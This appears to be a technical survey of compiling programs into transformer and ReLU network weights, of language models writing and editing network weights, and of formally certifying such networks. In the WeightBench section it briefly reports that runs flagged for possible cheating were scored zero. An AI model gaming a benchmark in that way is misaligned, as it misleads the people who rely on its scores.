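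*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) fits 22 kinds of instructions into eight layers. All the instructions share one layer that subtracts. The network adds a number by subtracting its negative and copies a number by subtracting zero. A compiler translates a subset of C into these instructions. The standard version has 4.7 million weights, 99.9 percent of them zero, and room for 928 instructions and 64 numbers of 8 bits each. Turkcan has used the design to run a Sudoku solver and a few simple games. It is slow because every pass processes the whole table to carry out one instruction. An instruction takes about 10 milliseconds on a good graphics card, so a game that needs 500 instructions per update takes about five seconds to update.

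Loom can fail without an error message when a program goes outside the interpreter's domain. One of its instructions reads from an address that the program has computed. If that address doesn't exist, the attention head matches some other column, and the program continues with the wrong number.

### Percepta's WebAssembly interpreter

Loom overwrites its memory on every pass. A language model can't do that, because it produces one token at a time and never changes the earlier ones. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), a post from the AI company Percepta, describes an interpreter that works within this restriction. It runs WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set into which compilers can translate C and other languages. Given a program as input, the network writes a trace, a record of what each instruction does. For 3 + 5, the trace shows a 3 going onto the stack, then a 5, then an 8 replacing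 both. The memory exists only in this trace, so to read a memory cell, an attention head has to find the last entry that wrote to that cell.

The network has seven layers, a residual stream of 36 dimensions, and 18 attention heads per layer with two dimensions each. According to the code printed in the post, it has 63,504 weights, not counting the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. Despite the post's title, it is far too small to be a useful language model. Other projects have since put processors inside pretrained language models, and *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists some of them.

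Tzamos reports a speed of more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, with at most five tokens per instruction. In one demonstration, the network runs a Sudoku solver and solves a famously hard puzzle in under three minutes, enough time for about five million tokens at this speed. The post's claim of "millions of steps in seconds" seems overstated, since a million tokens take about 33 seconds at 30,000 per second.

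### Finding a memory cell with two numbers

Giannou and colleagues' addresses need one dimension for every bit, but Percepta's heads have only two dimensions. One would not be enough, because the product of a query and a key is always highest for either the largest key or the smallest, never for one in between. In two dimensions, an entry that writes to cell *j* can have the key (2j, −j²), and a request for cell *i* the query (i, 1). The score is their dot product:

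2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The term i² is the same for every key, and (i − j)² is zero only if *j* = *i*, so the right cell always has the highest score. These are the scores for a request for cell 3:

| cell *j* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| score | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

(The post prints the key without its minus sign. This must be a slip, since the highest address would then always win.)

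The right cell scores exactly 1 higher than its neighbors, whatever the address. With softmax it would get only 56 percent of the attention unless the network scaled up the scores. Percepta instead uses hard attention, which returns only the value whose key scores highest, or the average if several keys tie. But two entries that wrote to the same cell have the same key, and averaging them would mix the old content with the new, so the interpreter needs a way to prefer the later entry. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) makes this preference part of the attention rule, so that each query receives the value of the latest key that matches it exactly, or zeros if none does.

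Two-dimensional keys also make long traces practical. An ordinary transformer compares each new query with every earlier key, so the work per token grows in proportion to the length of the trace. Two-dimensional keys can be treated as points in a plane, and the query as a direction. The highest-scoring key is the point farthest in that direction, which is always a corner of the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form around all the points. Along the upper side of the hull, the scores rise to a peak and then fall, so a search can start in the middle, check which side the scores rise toward, discard the other half, and repeat. This takes about 20 rounds for a million corners, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of corners.

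The keys (2j, −j²) all lie on a parabola, so every address in use is a corner of the convex hull, and taking the hull removes only duplicates. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) therefore calls the talk of convex hulls slightly misleading and attributes the speedup to the single peak in the scores.

### How many addresses the arithmetic allows

The correct address's lead of 1 is reliable only while the arithmetic is exact, and the scores grow with the square of the address. Float32 represents every whole number exactly up to 2²⁴, which is 4,096². The product 2ij can be twice as large, but it is always even, and float32 represents even numbers exactly up to 2²⁵. The lookup is therefore reliable for all addresses up to 4,096.

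A request for the next cell, 4,097, can fail. The correct scores for cells 4,096, 4,097 and 4,098 are 16,785,408, 16,785,409 and 16,785,408. If the hardware rounds to float32 after every operation, all three scores become 16,785,408, and hard attention returns the average of the three cells. Double precision, a 64-bit format, represents every integer up to 2⁵³ exactly, which raises the limit to about 94.9 million. That should be enough for most programs, but float32 is not enough if a head uses this method to look up positions in a trace of a million tokens.

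Comparing addresses bit by bit largely avoids the problem, since the score can't exceed the number of bits. Brösamle uses keys of this kind to prove that a transformer can simulate any word-RAM, a simplified model of a modern computer whose memory cells each hold a word of *w* bits. The number format the transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of *w*. The program is part of the weights in this construction, but it can itself be an interpreter.

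### Attempts to rebuild the design

Percepta's post came without code or weights, so the rebuild described on austegard.com started from the post alone. A software architect directed the coding agent Claude Code, which did the work in a day and a half. The rebuilt network has 12 kinds of instructions and 964 weights set by calculation. It produced the same trace as a conventional interpreter, token for token, on every test program, including one for Fibonacci numbers and one that multiplies by repeated addition. At 50,000 entries, the fast lookup took 1/35 as long as a full scan.

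This is good evidence that the design works, but weaker evidence about Percepta's own network, since WebAssembly has around 200 kinds of instructions. oaustegard's *llm-as-computer* documents a later version of the rebuild that has 55. The same page reports speeds of up to 126 million steps per second. That leaves about eight billionths of a second per step, hardly enough for one search through a long trace, so the fastest version presumably finds its values more directly.

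Percepta has since published its own code as transformer-vm. An outside port, *mlx-transformer-vm*, comes with tests that compare it with Percepta's code on small examples such as addition and Fibonacci numbers. The port doesn't yet include the step that constructs the weights or the transformer that uses them, so the tests check the interpreter's logic but not the network.

### A correct interpreter and a correct program

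Tzamos writes that "if the compiled solver is correct, the transformer's execution is correct as well." The post doesn't prove this, but a claim about an interpreter's correctness should take this form. A proof that an interpreter is correct covers every program and input, and it shows that each step of the trace follows the instruction's rules, as long as the program stays within the limits of memory and precision. Under Brösamle's theorem, which has the same form, if the simulated computer stops on an input and gives an output, the transformer generates the same output, though whether that output is the right answer depends on the program.

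The network can carry out every instruction correctly and still give a wrong answer if the program has a bug. If a programmer forgets the third instruction of the addition program above, which sets z back to 0, the first run still gives 3 + 4 = 7. But if the program runs again to add another 3, z goes from −3 to −6, and y becomes 13 instead of 10. Overflow can also produce a wrong sum when the network makes no mistake. Loom's subtraction layer comes with a proof, and Turkcan also checked it on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers, but with 8-bit numbers 100 + 100 still comes out as −56, as the rules require.

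So the program needs its own proof, and so does the compiler if the program is in C. The program's proof must also show that it never leaves the interpreter's domain, for example by reading from an address that doesn't exist. This is a lot of work for a long program, but programmers can use established methods for ordinary code, and the proofs carry over to the network if the interpreter is correct. Sometimes it is easier to check the answer. A few lines of code can confirm that a completed Sudoku grid obeys the rules and keeps the given digits, even if nobody has verified the solver, but they can't guarantee that the solver will finish.

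*llm provable computer*, a rebuild in the programming language Rust, produces a cryptographic proof for each run. Someone who doesn't trust the operator can use the proof to confirm that a given program produced the claimed output. If the program contains a mistake, the proof still confirms the mistaken output.

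## Network weights written by language models

In weight-space programming, a language model writes or edits a network's weights without gradient descent. It works from a plain description of a task, sometimes with source code, whereas compilers and interpreters need a program in a formal language. Takehi and colleagues, four researchers at MIT, introduced the term on 2 November 2026 with eight experiments on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Other groups soon followed. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) lists studies in robotics, quantum circuits and medical imaging, and *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* describes using such weights to steer a real tractor.

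### Building a rule from ReLU units

A language model that can state a strategy as if-then rules can turn it into weights, because ReLU units express such rules exactly. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives the two constructions needed. The first is a step function, which is 1 if a whole number *f* is at least *c* and 0 otherwise:

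ReLU(f − c + 1) − ReLU(f − c)

If *f* is at least *c*, the first term is exactly one more than the second. If *f* is smaller, both terms are 0. This works only for whole numbers, since a value halfway between *c* − 1 and *c* would give 1/2. The second construction is a conjunction ("and") of *m* values that are each 0 or 1:

ReLU(g₁ + … + gₘ − (m − 1))

Like the units in ALTA's compiled rules, this one outputs 1 if all the values are 1 and 0 otherwise.

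Suppose a taxi should pick up customers if it has at least 3 units of fuel (f₁) and at least 2 customers are waiting (f₂). The two step functions take four units in the first layer:

h₁ = ReLU(f₁ − 2)
h₂ = ReLU(f₁ − 3)
h₃ = ReLU(f₂ − 1)
h₄ = ReLU(f₂ − 2)

One unit in the second layer subtracts and combines them, r = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ − 1).

| fuel f₁ | customers f₂ | h₁ − h₂ | h₃ − h₄ | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
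| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The output layer has one number for each action, and the taxi takes the action with the highest number. If *r* feeds into "pick up" with a weight of 10 and "refuel" has a constant bias of 1, the taxi picks up customers when the rule applies and refuels when it doesn't.

Astra's network for Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks, is built in much the same way. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of these units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle toward that column, and no part of the network uses information about the bricks.

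In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had two language models translate the network's weights back into Python without running the network. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states they tested. A network trained on the same game has almost no zero weights.

### What the model could see and run

In some of Takehi and colleagues' experiments, Astra had only the prompt and had to write out every number in a single reply. In others, it could write Python to analyze or set the weights, and could run the network a limited number of times.

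| Task | Weights in the network | Python | Runs of the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write networks for three small video games | 20,486 each | no | none | 517 points in Breakout |
| Write a network for Go on a 9×9 board | 1.5 million | yes | 0 to 50 | beat small trained networks |
| Repair a car controller | 172,000 | no | none, but one recorded failure | success rose from 0 to 100% |
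| Improve the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B at math | 800 million | yes | up to 50 | MATH-500 score rose from 7.9 to 48.1% |

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, calls the original post misleading because its summary goes straight from reading raw weights to the Qwen result, which suggests that one technique produced both. The networks that Astra handled from raw numbers alone had at most 172,000 weights, and every experiment on a language model used Python. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, also thinks the two topics should be treated separately. This seems right, since writing code to analyze a network is ordinary work for a machine learning engineer, unlike writing 20,000 weights in one reply.

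The video games come from MinAtar, a set of Atari games simplified to a 10×10 grid. For comparison, Takehi and colleagues trained networks of the same size with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for learning from rewards. After 500 million steps, the trained network scored 25 points in Breakout, against 517 for Astra's. The two scored almost the same in Asterix (55 to 53), and the trained network did clearly better in Seaquest (89 to 53). Goworek and colleagues suspect that the training was poorly tuned, because other researchers have reported about 679 points in Breakout with PPO, although their setup may differ. So the Breakout result shows that a network with written weights can play well, but it's weak evidence that writing weights works better than training them.

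The Go network computes features that human players use, such as whether a group of stones is about to be captured. Without running the network, Astra wrote one that won 54 to 55 percent of 2,000 games against each of two small trained networks. With 50 runs, it wrote one that won 81 to 84 percent. Against a trained network of the same size, the first won 26 to 43 percent and the second won 70 to 79 percent. Feedback from the runs apparently made a large difference, but Astra wrote only one network for each number of runs, so some of the difference could be luck.

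*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) sorts the eight experiments by the strength of their evidence. The four in the table count as measured, because they rest on hundreds or thousands of trials and anyone can check the published logs. The experiments in which Astra had to say what a network does are closer to anecdotes. Astra correctly named all four games and all three shapes, and picked the more flattering of two language models in all three pairs. Guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight.

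The results on writing weights have since held up quite well. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for three new Breakout networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307. In Seaquest, however, the average was only 26, half the original score. To check whether Astra had memorized a Breakout network, they also asked for networks for a mirrored and an upside-down version of the game. These averaged 515, while a network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version.

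### Written weights against written code

Maier points out that the original experiments lack an obvious comparison with the same strategy written as ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues made this comparison by giving each language model the same prompt twice, once asking for weights and once for a Python program.

| Language model | Released | Breakout, code | Breakout, weights | Asterix, code | Asterix, weights |
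|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 6 | 3 | 32 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jul 2026 | 580 | 31 | 25 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 2026 | 79 | 31 | 301 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sep 2026 | 626 | 112 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | 696 | 457 | 127 | 66 |

Code scored higher than networks in every case. Each code score comes from a single program, so small differences mean little, but most of these differences are not small. (The 112 for Claude Opus 5.5 counts two runs as zero because the model used up its output limit before writing any weights. Its one finished network scored 336.) The July models could already write strong Breakout or Asterix programs when their networks were still poor. The new ability in September was therefore mostly translating a strategy into weights, and even Astra's networks scored a third to a half lower than its code.

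The gap is just as clear on games that no language model can have seen. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* gave language models the source code of 20 unpublished puzzle games, but not the levels used for testing. With feedback on their first attempts, the four strongest models wrote Python players that solved 97 to 100 percent of the test episodes. When the models had to set the weights of a network with a fixed layout instead, the networks solved 33 to 56 percent.

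Much of this loss came from the layout. When the same models could design their own networks, they solved 68 to 90 percent, 79 percent on average. Python programs solved 91 percent when restricted to the same kinds of loops as these networks, so writing weights still lowered the share solved somewhat.

Transformers seem to be a particularly poor architecture for language models to write weights for. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, language models that could choose any structure for answering multiple-choice questions chose a table with one fact per row. One such design was more accurate than the best transformer written by the same language model, with about 1,800 times fewer parameters. Ordinary pretrained language models were more accurate than either.

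The work above concerns tasks that a program can solve. Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, without showing it any images. Astra designed detectors for strokes and loops, and its three networks averaged 50 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. But comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82 percent, and a trained network with the same layout gets 97 percent.

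Written networks can do better at this task if the writer learns something about the data. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 fifty attempts at a digit network with 5,994 weights. After each attempt, Claude saw the network's error and which digits the network had confused on 10,000 training images. The three final networks scored between 88 and 91 percent on new images. Claude used about half of the attempts to take measurements, then built the classifier from them. This is close to fitting a network to data by hand, which the strict definition of weight-space programming excludes.

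Other projects start explicitly from data. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026), a language model is given a complete dataset and writes every weight as a number, without running any code. Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* describes a hybrid network in which a program written by a language model fills 97 percent of the stored weights with statistics from a large body of text, and gradient descent then trains the rest. The network predicts text better than a trained model with the same number of parameters, but the weights filled by the program record what the text contains and don't implement a specification.

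### How often the writers succeed

Success rates are much higher with a precise specification. Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 30 new specifications at random: ten check-digit schemes, ten internet routing tables, five tax schedules and five invented calendars. They gave each one to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote a Python script to set the weights. The script could calculate constants from the specification, but Claude was not allowed to run the network, fit it or search for weights. Only the first submission counted.

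One of the check-digit schemes shows what this involved. Each of eight digits contributes a number that depends on its position, and the whole string is valid if the total is divisible by 13. In the first position, for example, a 0 contributes 7 × 2 = 14. Claude reduced every contribution modulo 13, so 14 became 1, and stored the results as weights. The total *s* is then at most 8 × 12 = 96, and the network only has to recognize the eight multiples of 13 from 0 to 91. The difference between two neighboring step functions does this, because

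ReLU(s − k + 1) − 2 ReLU(s − k) + ReLU(s − k − 1)

is 1 if *s* equals *k* and 0 for every other whole number. All ten check-digit networks use a row of such bumps.

Of the 30 networks, 25 were certified exact on every input in the domain. The other five, for the tax schedules, passed a looser test that Bhattacharjee and colleagues had set in advance. It allowed an error of up to one dollar at every whole-dollar income up to $2 million. Each network's largest error was between 7 and 11 cents.

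Because the specifications were random, Claude can't have memorized the answers, but all four kinds of task are familiar. It also mattered that the script could do the arithmetic. In an earlier network for finding the day of the week, a Claude model wrote one constant from memory as 4 instead of 5, so every answer was a day off.

Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, succeeded on 23 of the same 30 specifications. In a second round, a less compressed version had more room for reasoning and could correct its script after Python errors, and it succeeded on 25. The model succeeded on all the routing tables in both rounds, but failed on all five calendars in the first and four in the second.

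Gross had equally good results with small planning problems. Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, wrote networks for three simulated environments, and in all 18 runs the first network reached the goal with the highest possible probability. The most common mistake was a table of weights with the wrong number of rows, which an automatic check caught. But Goworek and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's Breakout networks scored only 2 to 12 points. Success seems to depend a great deal on how complicated the strategy has to be.

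Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested a wider range of skills with 42 tasks. A score of 1 means complete success, with deductions for damaging a network's other abilities, changing many weights or running the network often.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what a network does | 10 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repair a network | 13 | 0.40 | 0.57 (9 tasks) |
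| Recognize impossible edits | 5 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Write a network from nothing | 6 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Compress a network without data | 8 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Writing separated strong models from weak ones more than any other skill. The small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 0.37, and DeepSeek v4-flash scored 0. These scores are lower bounds, because Marasini and colleagues gave zero to every run their software flagged for possible cheating, and they had not yet reviewed any of the flagged runs.

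### Editing a trained network to raise a score

The low scores for repairs reflect how editing a trained network differs from writing one. A writer with a specification decides what each unit is for, and anyone can check the finished network against the specification. An editor has to work with weights that gradient descent produced, and usually aims for a higher score on a test, which defines the right behavior only for the questions it contains.

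In the best-known example, the Qwen experiment, Astra found that the model often got stuck repeating itself, and traced this repetition to one direction in the residual stream that the MLPs of two layers wrote to. Astra removed this direction by changing 131,072 weights, 0.016 percent of the total. Before the edit, 93 percent of the model's answers on the math test MATH-500 reached the length limit, so its score of 7.9 percent mostly reflected this repetition. After the edit, 33 percent of answers reached the limit, and the score was 48.1 percent.

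Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, its score rose only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 percent. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) reports an audit in which changes to Qwen's settings also recovered much of the lost performance. Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a good human researcher could have done the same work, which may be true but doesn't make the edit less useful.

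A bigger problem for assurance is that nobody can say what else the edit changed. When allowed 10 runs of the network, Astra made an edit that raised the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 21 to 49 percent. A different edit, made with 25 runs, reached only 40 percent, and one made with 50 runs reached 62 percent. Astra made one attempt at each limit, and the results could be compared only by running more tests.

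A better understanding of trained weights would help, but language models don't seem to have it yet. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of small image classifiers, without any tools. Claude did the local arithmetic well. In a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs, it found that the outputs fall into two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude still found the two groups but assigned the class names in their usual order, so it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted. It also mistook a nearly perfect classifier of satellite images for one trained on animal photos. Ahmed tested only reading, so these failures aren't evidence against written networks, because writing them doesn't require interpreting trained weights.

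An edit can also raise a score while breaking a requirement that the score doesn't measure. In one of Gross's experiments, a vehicle had to keep a reserve of fuel. A language model wrote a network for this task, then edited it to agree more often with a set of optimal actions. Agreement rose to 98.4 percent, but the network no longer met the fuel requirement. Gross had stated the requirement formally, so a model checker could compute the probability of breaking it. This check found the fault, and one more edit fixed it.

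## Proving that a constructed network meets its specification

There are two ways to prove a constructed network correct. One is to prove that the compiler is correct, which covers every network it produces. The other is to certify a single finished set of weights, which can be done no matter who wrote them. Either way, the proof usually can't rely on running the network on every input, because most useful domains are far too large.

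### Proofs about the compiler

Sheneman (2026), in *The Neural Compiler*, proves a theorem of this sort for a compiler that turns formulas into modules for PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. The formula for the period of a pendulum, k√(L/g), becomes three steps:

t₁ = L / g
t₂ = √t₁
t₃ = k × t₂

Each step of the program applies one basic operation to inputs, constants or earlier results. The proof uses structural induction, following the way the program is put together. The inputs and constants are correct to begin with. If a step's operands are correct, so is its result, because the module calls PyTorch's own function for that operation. The last result is therefore correct, however long the formula is. For a loop, the same argument applies to each pass.

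The theorem holds on what Sheneman calls the safe domain, where the program never divides by zero, takes the square root of a negative number or takes the logarithm of a number that isn't positive. In the example, g can't be zero and L/g can't be negative. The language also has matrix inversion and recursion up to a depth limit, which the definition of the safe domain doesn't cover. A complete proof would also have to exclude matrices without an inverse and recursion past that limit.

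The theorem compares the module with the program as PyTorch would calculate it, including rounding, and doesn't bound the result's distance from the true value. The module runs a list of PyTorch instructions rather than expressing the formula in tables of weights. This avoids the hardest part of building a network and makes the proof much like one for an ordinary compiler.

Cybertron, a programming language for proofs about transformers, comes closer to real weights. In *Transformers Are Efficient Compilers, Provably* (2025), Zhai, Zhang and colleagues use it to prove that fairly small transformers can parse programs in a C-like language and find type errors in them. Each basic operation in Cybertron comes with a proof that a transformer can perform it. For example, an MLP can compute "and", "or" and "not" at each position, and an attention head can give each token the nearest non-empty value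 to its left. Other proofs cover combinations of these operations, so a long program needs no separate proof about its weights.

Combinations of the basic operations rely on Cybertron's types. A type is a finite set of values, each represented by a fixed vector. If a program passes the type checker, every operation receives only vectors that represent allowed values. The proofs for the basic operations depend on this. For example, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "and" correctly if a and b are 0 or 1, but gives 2 if both are 1.5.

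A type checker can't establish that a parser parses correctly. Zhai and colleagues argue for the parser's correctness in ordinary mathematical prose, and they also ran the Cybertron code on a range of inputs. They describe the code as only part of the proof. Their theorems cover transformers with hard attention and no layer normalization, and the researchers state that suitable weights exist but don't list them.

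### Fewer cases than inputs

Certification begins after somebody has written the network's weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of their 15 constructed networks as exact, and proved that another, which calculates income tax, is never wrong by more than $1.90. The remaining two decode noisy signals and detect motion among random dots. No network can always be right at these tasks, so the researchers compared both with the best possible statistical rule. All the certificates use exact arithmetic, and a separate argument about rounding extends them to float32.

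Enumeration, or running the network on every input, is practical even for some large domains because one input can stand for many others. The routing network reads a 32-bit internet address and picks one of eight output ports. Its routing table lists prefixes, which are the initial bits of addresses, and the longest matching prefix determines the port. No prefix in the table is longer than 20 bits, so the specification doesn't depend on the last 12 bits of an address. The network doesn't either, because all its weights for those bits are zero. Running it on one address for each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of the first 20 bits therefore covers all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) addresses, with each tested address standing for 4,096.

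In six of the ten networks that Claude wrote for new routing tables, each matching prefix of length *k* adds 2ᵏ to the score of its port. Suppose that the prefixes 1 and 10 lead to port A, and 101 leads to port B. For an address that starts with 101, port A scores 2 + 4 = 6 and port B scores 8. The port with the longest matching prefix always scores highest, because the smaller powers of two add up to less than the next one. The certificate doesn't rely on this argument, and it would also expose a mistake in a single weight.

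Enumeration can also prove a property that allows more than one right answer. For example, a network that plays tic-tac-toe was required never to lose. In 33 of 694 positions, the network gave several moves the same top score, so its choice would depend on the software running it. The check therefore followed every tied move as well as every reply by the opponent. The network lost none of the resulting 1,264 games.

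### The card-number check

The Luhn check, which catches typing errors in card numbers, has 10¹⁶ possible inputs of 16 digits. Checking them all at a billion per second would take almost four months, but the rule itself is simple. Every other digit is doubled, starting with the first, and if the result has two digits, they are added together, so 8 becomes 16 and then 7. The number is valid if the sum of these results and the unchanged digits is divisible by 10.

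| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution if doubled | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Contribution otherwise | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

For the number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the first digit contributes 8, the seven other doubled digits contribute 2 each, and the remaining eight contribute 1 each. The total is 8 + 14 + 8 = 30, so the number is valid.

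Each of the 16 digits contributes between 0 and 9, so the total lies between 0 and 144. If the network's answer depends only on the total, there are 145 cases to check. One wrong weight could make that assumption false, so a certificate can't rely on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore used dynamic programming, which processes the digits one at a time and merges partial strings that can no longer lead to different results.

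After each digit, the checker keeps a list of states. A state consists of the hidden units' sums so far, calculated from the network's actual weights, and the remainder so far according to the specification. If two partial strings have the same state, any digits that follow will give the same result for both, so the checker needs to continue only one of them.

| Digits read | Partial strings | States |
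|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 19 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 28 |
| 8 | 100 million | 73 |
| 16 | 10¹⁶ | 145 |

Trying all ten next digits in every state takes only 10,960 steps. The checker then calculates the network's output for the 145 final states and compares each with the remainder. If the weight for a 7 in the third position were wrong, strings with that digit would produce hidden sums that don't match their remainder. These sums would appear as extra states, and the certificate would fail if any of them gave a wrong output.

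### Patterns and solvers

The Sudoku network decides whether a completely filled grid obeys the rules. There are 9⁸¹ such grids, about 2 × 10⁷⁷, and their cells interact too much for dynamic programming to be an obvious choice. The certificate is instead a template check, which compares every weight with a pattern known to work. The network has 243 hidden units, one for each of the nine digits in each of the 27 groups (rows, columns and boxes). In the natural design, which fits the published count of 2,674 nonzero weights and biases, each unit computes ReLU(1 − n), where *n* is the number of times its digit occurs in its group. The result is 1 if the digit is missing and 0 otherwise. The grid is valid exactly when all 243 units output 0, because a group of nine cells that contains all nine digits cannot repeat any of them.

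This argument covers every filled grid, but only for networks with this design. The trained Sudoku network that scored 100 percent in tests would fail the template check even if it were correct on every grid, because nothing in gradient descent favors this pattern.

A solver can do some of this reasoning. One of the networks decides whether the white king in a chess position is in check. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked it with Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which looks for values that meet a set of logical and arithmetical conditions or proves that there are none. The conditions described an allowed board and the network's calculation, and required the network's answer to be wrong under the rules of chess. For each square on which the king could stand, Z3 proved that no allowed board leads to a wrong answer.

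This certificate covers all boards with at most one piece per square, exactly one white king and no contact between the two kings. The team had also tested 100,132 legal positions from random games and found no errors. But only 2.76 percent of these contained a check, so the tests included fewer than 3,000 examples of what the network is meant to detect. Using an SMT solver requires less insight into the design than a template check does, but the solver's running time can grow very quickly with the network's size.

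Income is harder to enumerate than chess boards because it can be any amount. But for each filing status, the tax schedule is a line made of straight pieces, and so is the output of a ReLU network with a single varying input. Their difference is too, so it must be largest at an end of the range or where one of the lines bends. Checking these points with exact fractions covers every income from $0 to $2 million. The largest error is 2.1 cents in exact arithmetic, and almost all of the $1.90 bound comes from possible rounding.

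### Inputs of any length or size

Some networks accept inputs of any length. The gene finder, a recurrent network, reads DNA one codon at a time and carries a few numbers from each codon to the next. A codon is a group of three letters that stands for an amino acid or a signal such as "stop". The network should output the amino acid inside a gene and "not in a gene" elsewhere. The checker applied each of the 64 codons to the initial numbers, then did the same for every new set of numbers that came up. It found only three sets in total, and all 3 × 64 = 192 combinations of set and codon gave the right result. The network is therefore exact on DNA of any length, provided that reading starts at the beginning of a codon.

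This search finishes only if the network keeps returning to the same few states. The shortest-path network, which must work on graphs of any size, needs an induction instead. It stores a "closeness" for each node, which is 4,096 at the source and 0 everywhere else. In each round, a node takes the closeness of each neighbor minus the length of the edge between them, and keeps the largest of these numbers and its own. Suppose that edges of length 5 and 2 lead from the source to A and B, and an edge of length 2 joins B and A:

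| Round | Source | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 4,091 | 4,094 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 4,092 | 4,094 |

The output is 4,096 minus the closeness, so A is at distance 4 and B at distance 2. In the second round, the network finds a route to A through B that is shorter than the direct edge.

The claim is that after *t* rounds, each node's closeness is 4,096 − *d*, where *d* is the length of the shortest route from the source with at most *t* edges, or 0 if that number is negative or no such route exists. The claim is true at the start, since only the source is reachable without an edge. Suppose it holds after *t* rounds. If the shortest route to a node with at most *t* + 1 edges uses no more than *t*, the node already has the right value. Otherwise the route reaches a neighbor in *t* edges and then uses one more, and the right value is the neighbor's closeness minus the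 length of that last edge, or 0 if the result is negative. Taking the largest of these values selects the shortest route, so the claim also holds after *t* + 1 rounds. In a graph with *n* nodes, no shortest route needs more than *n* − 1 edges, so *n* − 1 rounds are enough.

The remaining step is to show that the weights select the larger of two numbers. If *c* is the node's own closeness and *m* is the best value from its neighbors, the network computes ReLU(c) + ReLU(m − c), which is *m* if *m* is larger and *c* otherwise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this on all 16.8 million pairs of values that can occur when edges have whole-number lengths from 1 to 5. The check covers one node in one round, and the induction extends the result to every graph.

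The proof also shows where the network fails. On a path with edges of length 5, the node 819 edges from the source has a distance of 4,095 and a closeness of 1, so the output is correct. The next node has a distance of 4,100, but its closeness can't go below 0, so the output is 4,096. Bhattacharjee and colleagues predicted that the first error would occur at edge 820, and it did. In a graph of 200 nodes, no distance can exceed 199 × 5 = 995, so the earlier tests on such graphs could not have found this fault.

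A similar proof covers a network that computes distances in a maze. Each cell's behavior depends only on the cell and its four neighbors, so checking 80 combinations is enough to certify the network for grids of any size.

### Policies in an uncertain environment

When a network controls a vehicle or plays a game, the right output for a single input is often unclear because it depends on what happens later. Gross therefore states requirements for the whole course of events. The environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of the next states for each state and action. The network acts as a policy, choosing one action in every state. Only chance then determines the next state, so the result is a Markov chain.

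Gross writes requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). For a robot that has to reach a goal safely, one might write

P≥0.99(¬collision U goal)

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The robot must reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.99, without colliding on the way.

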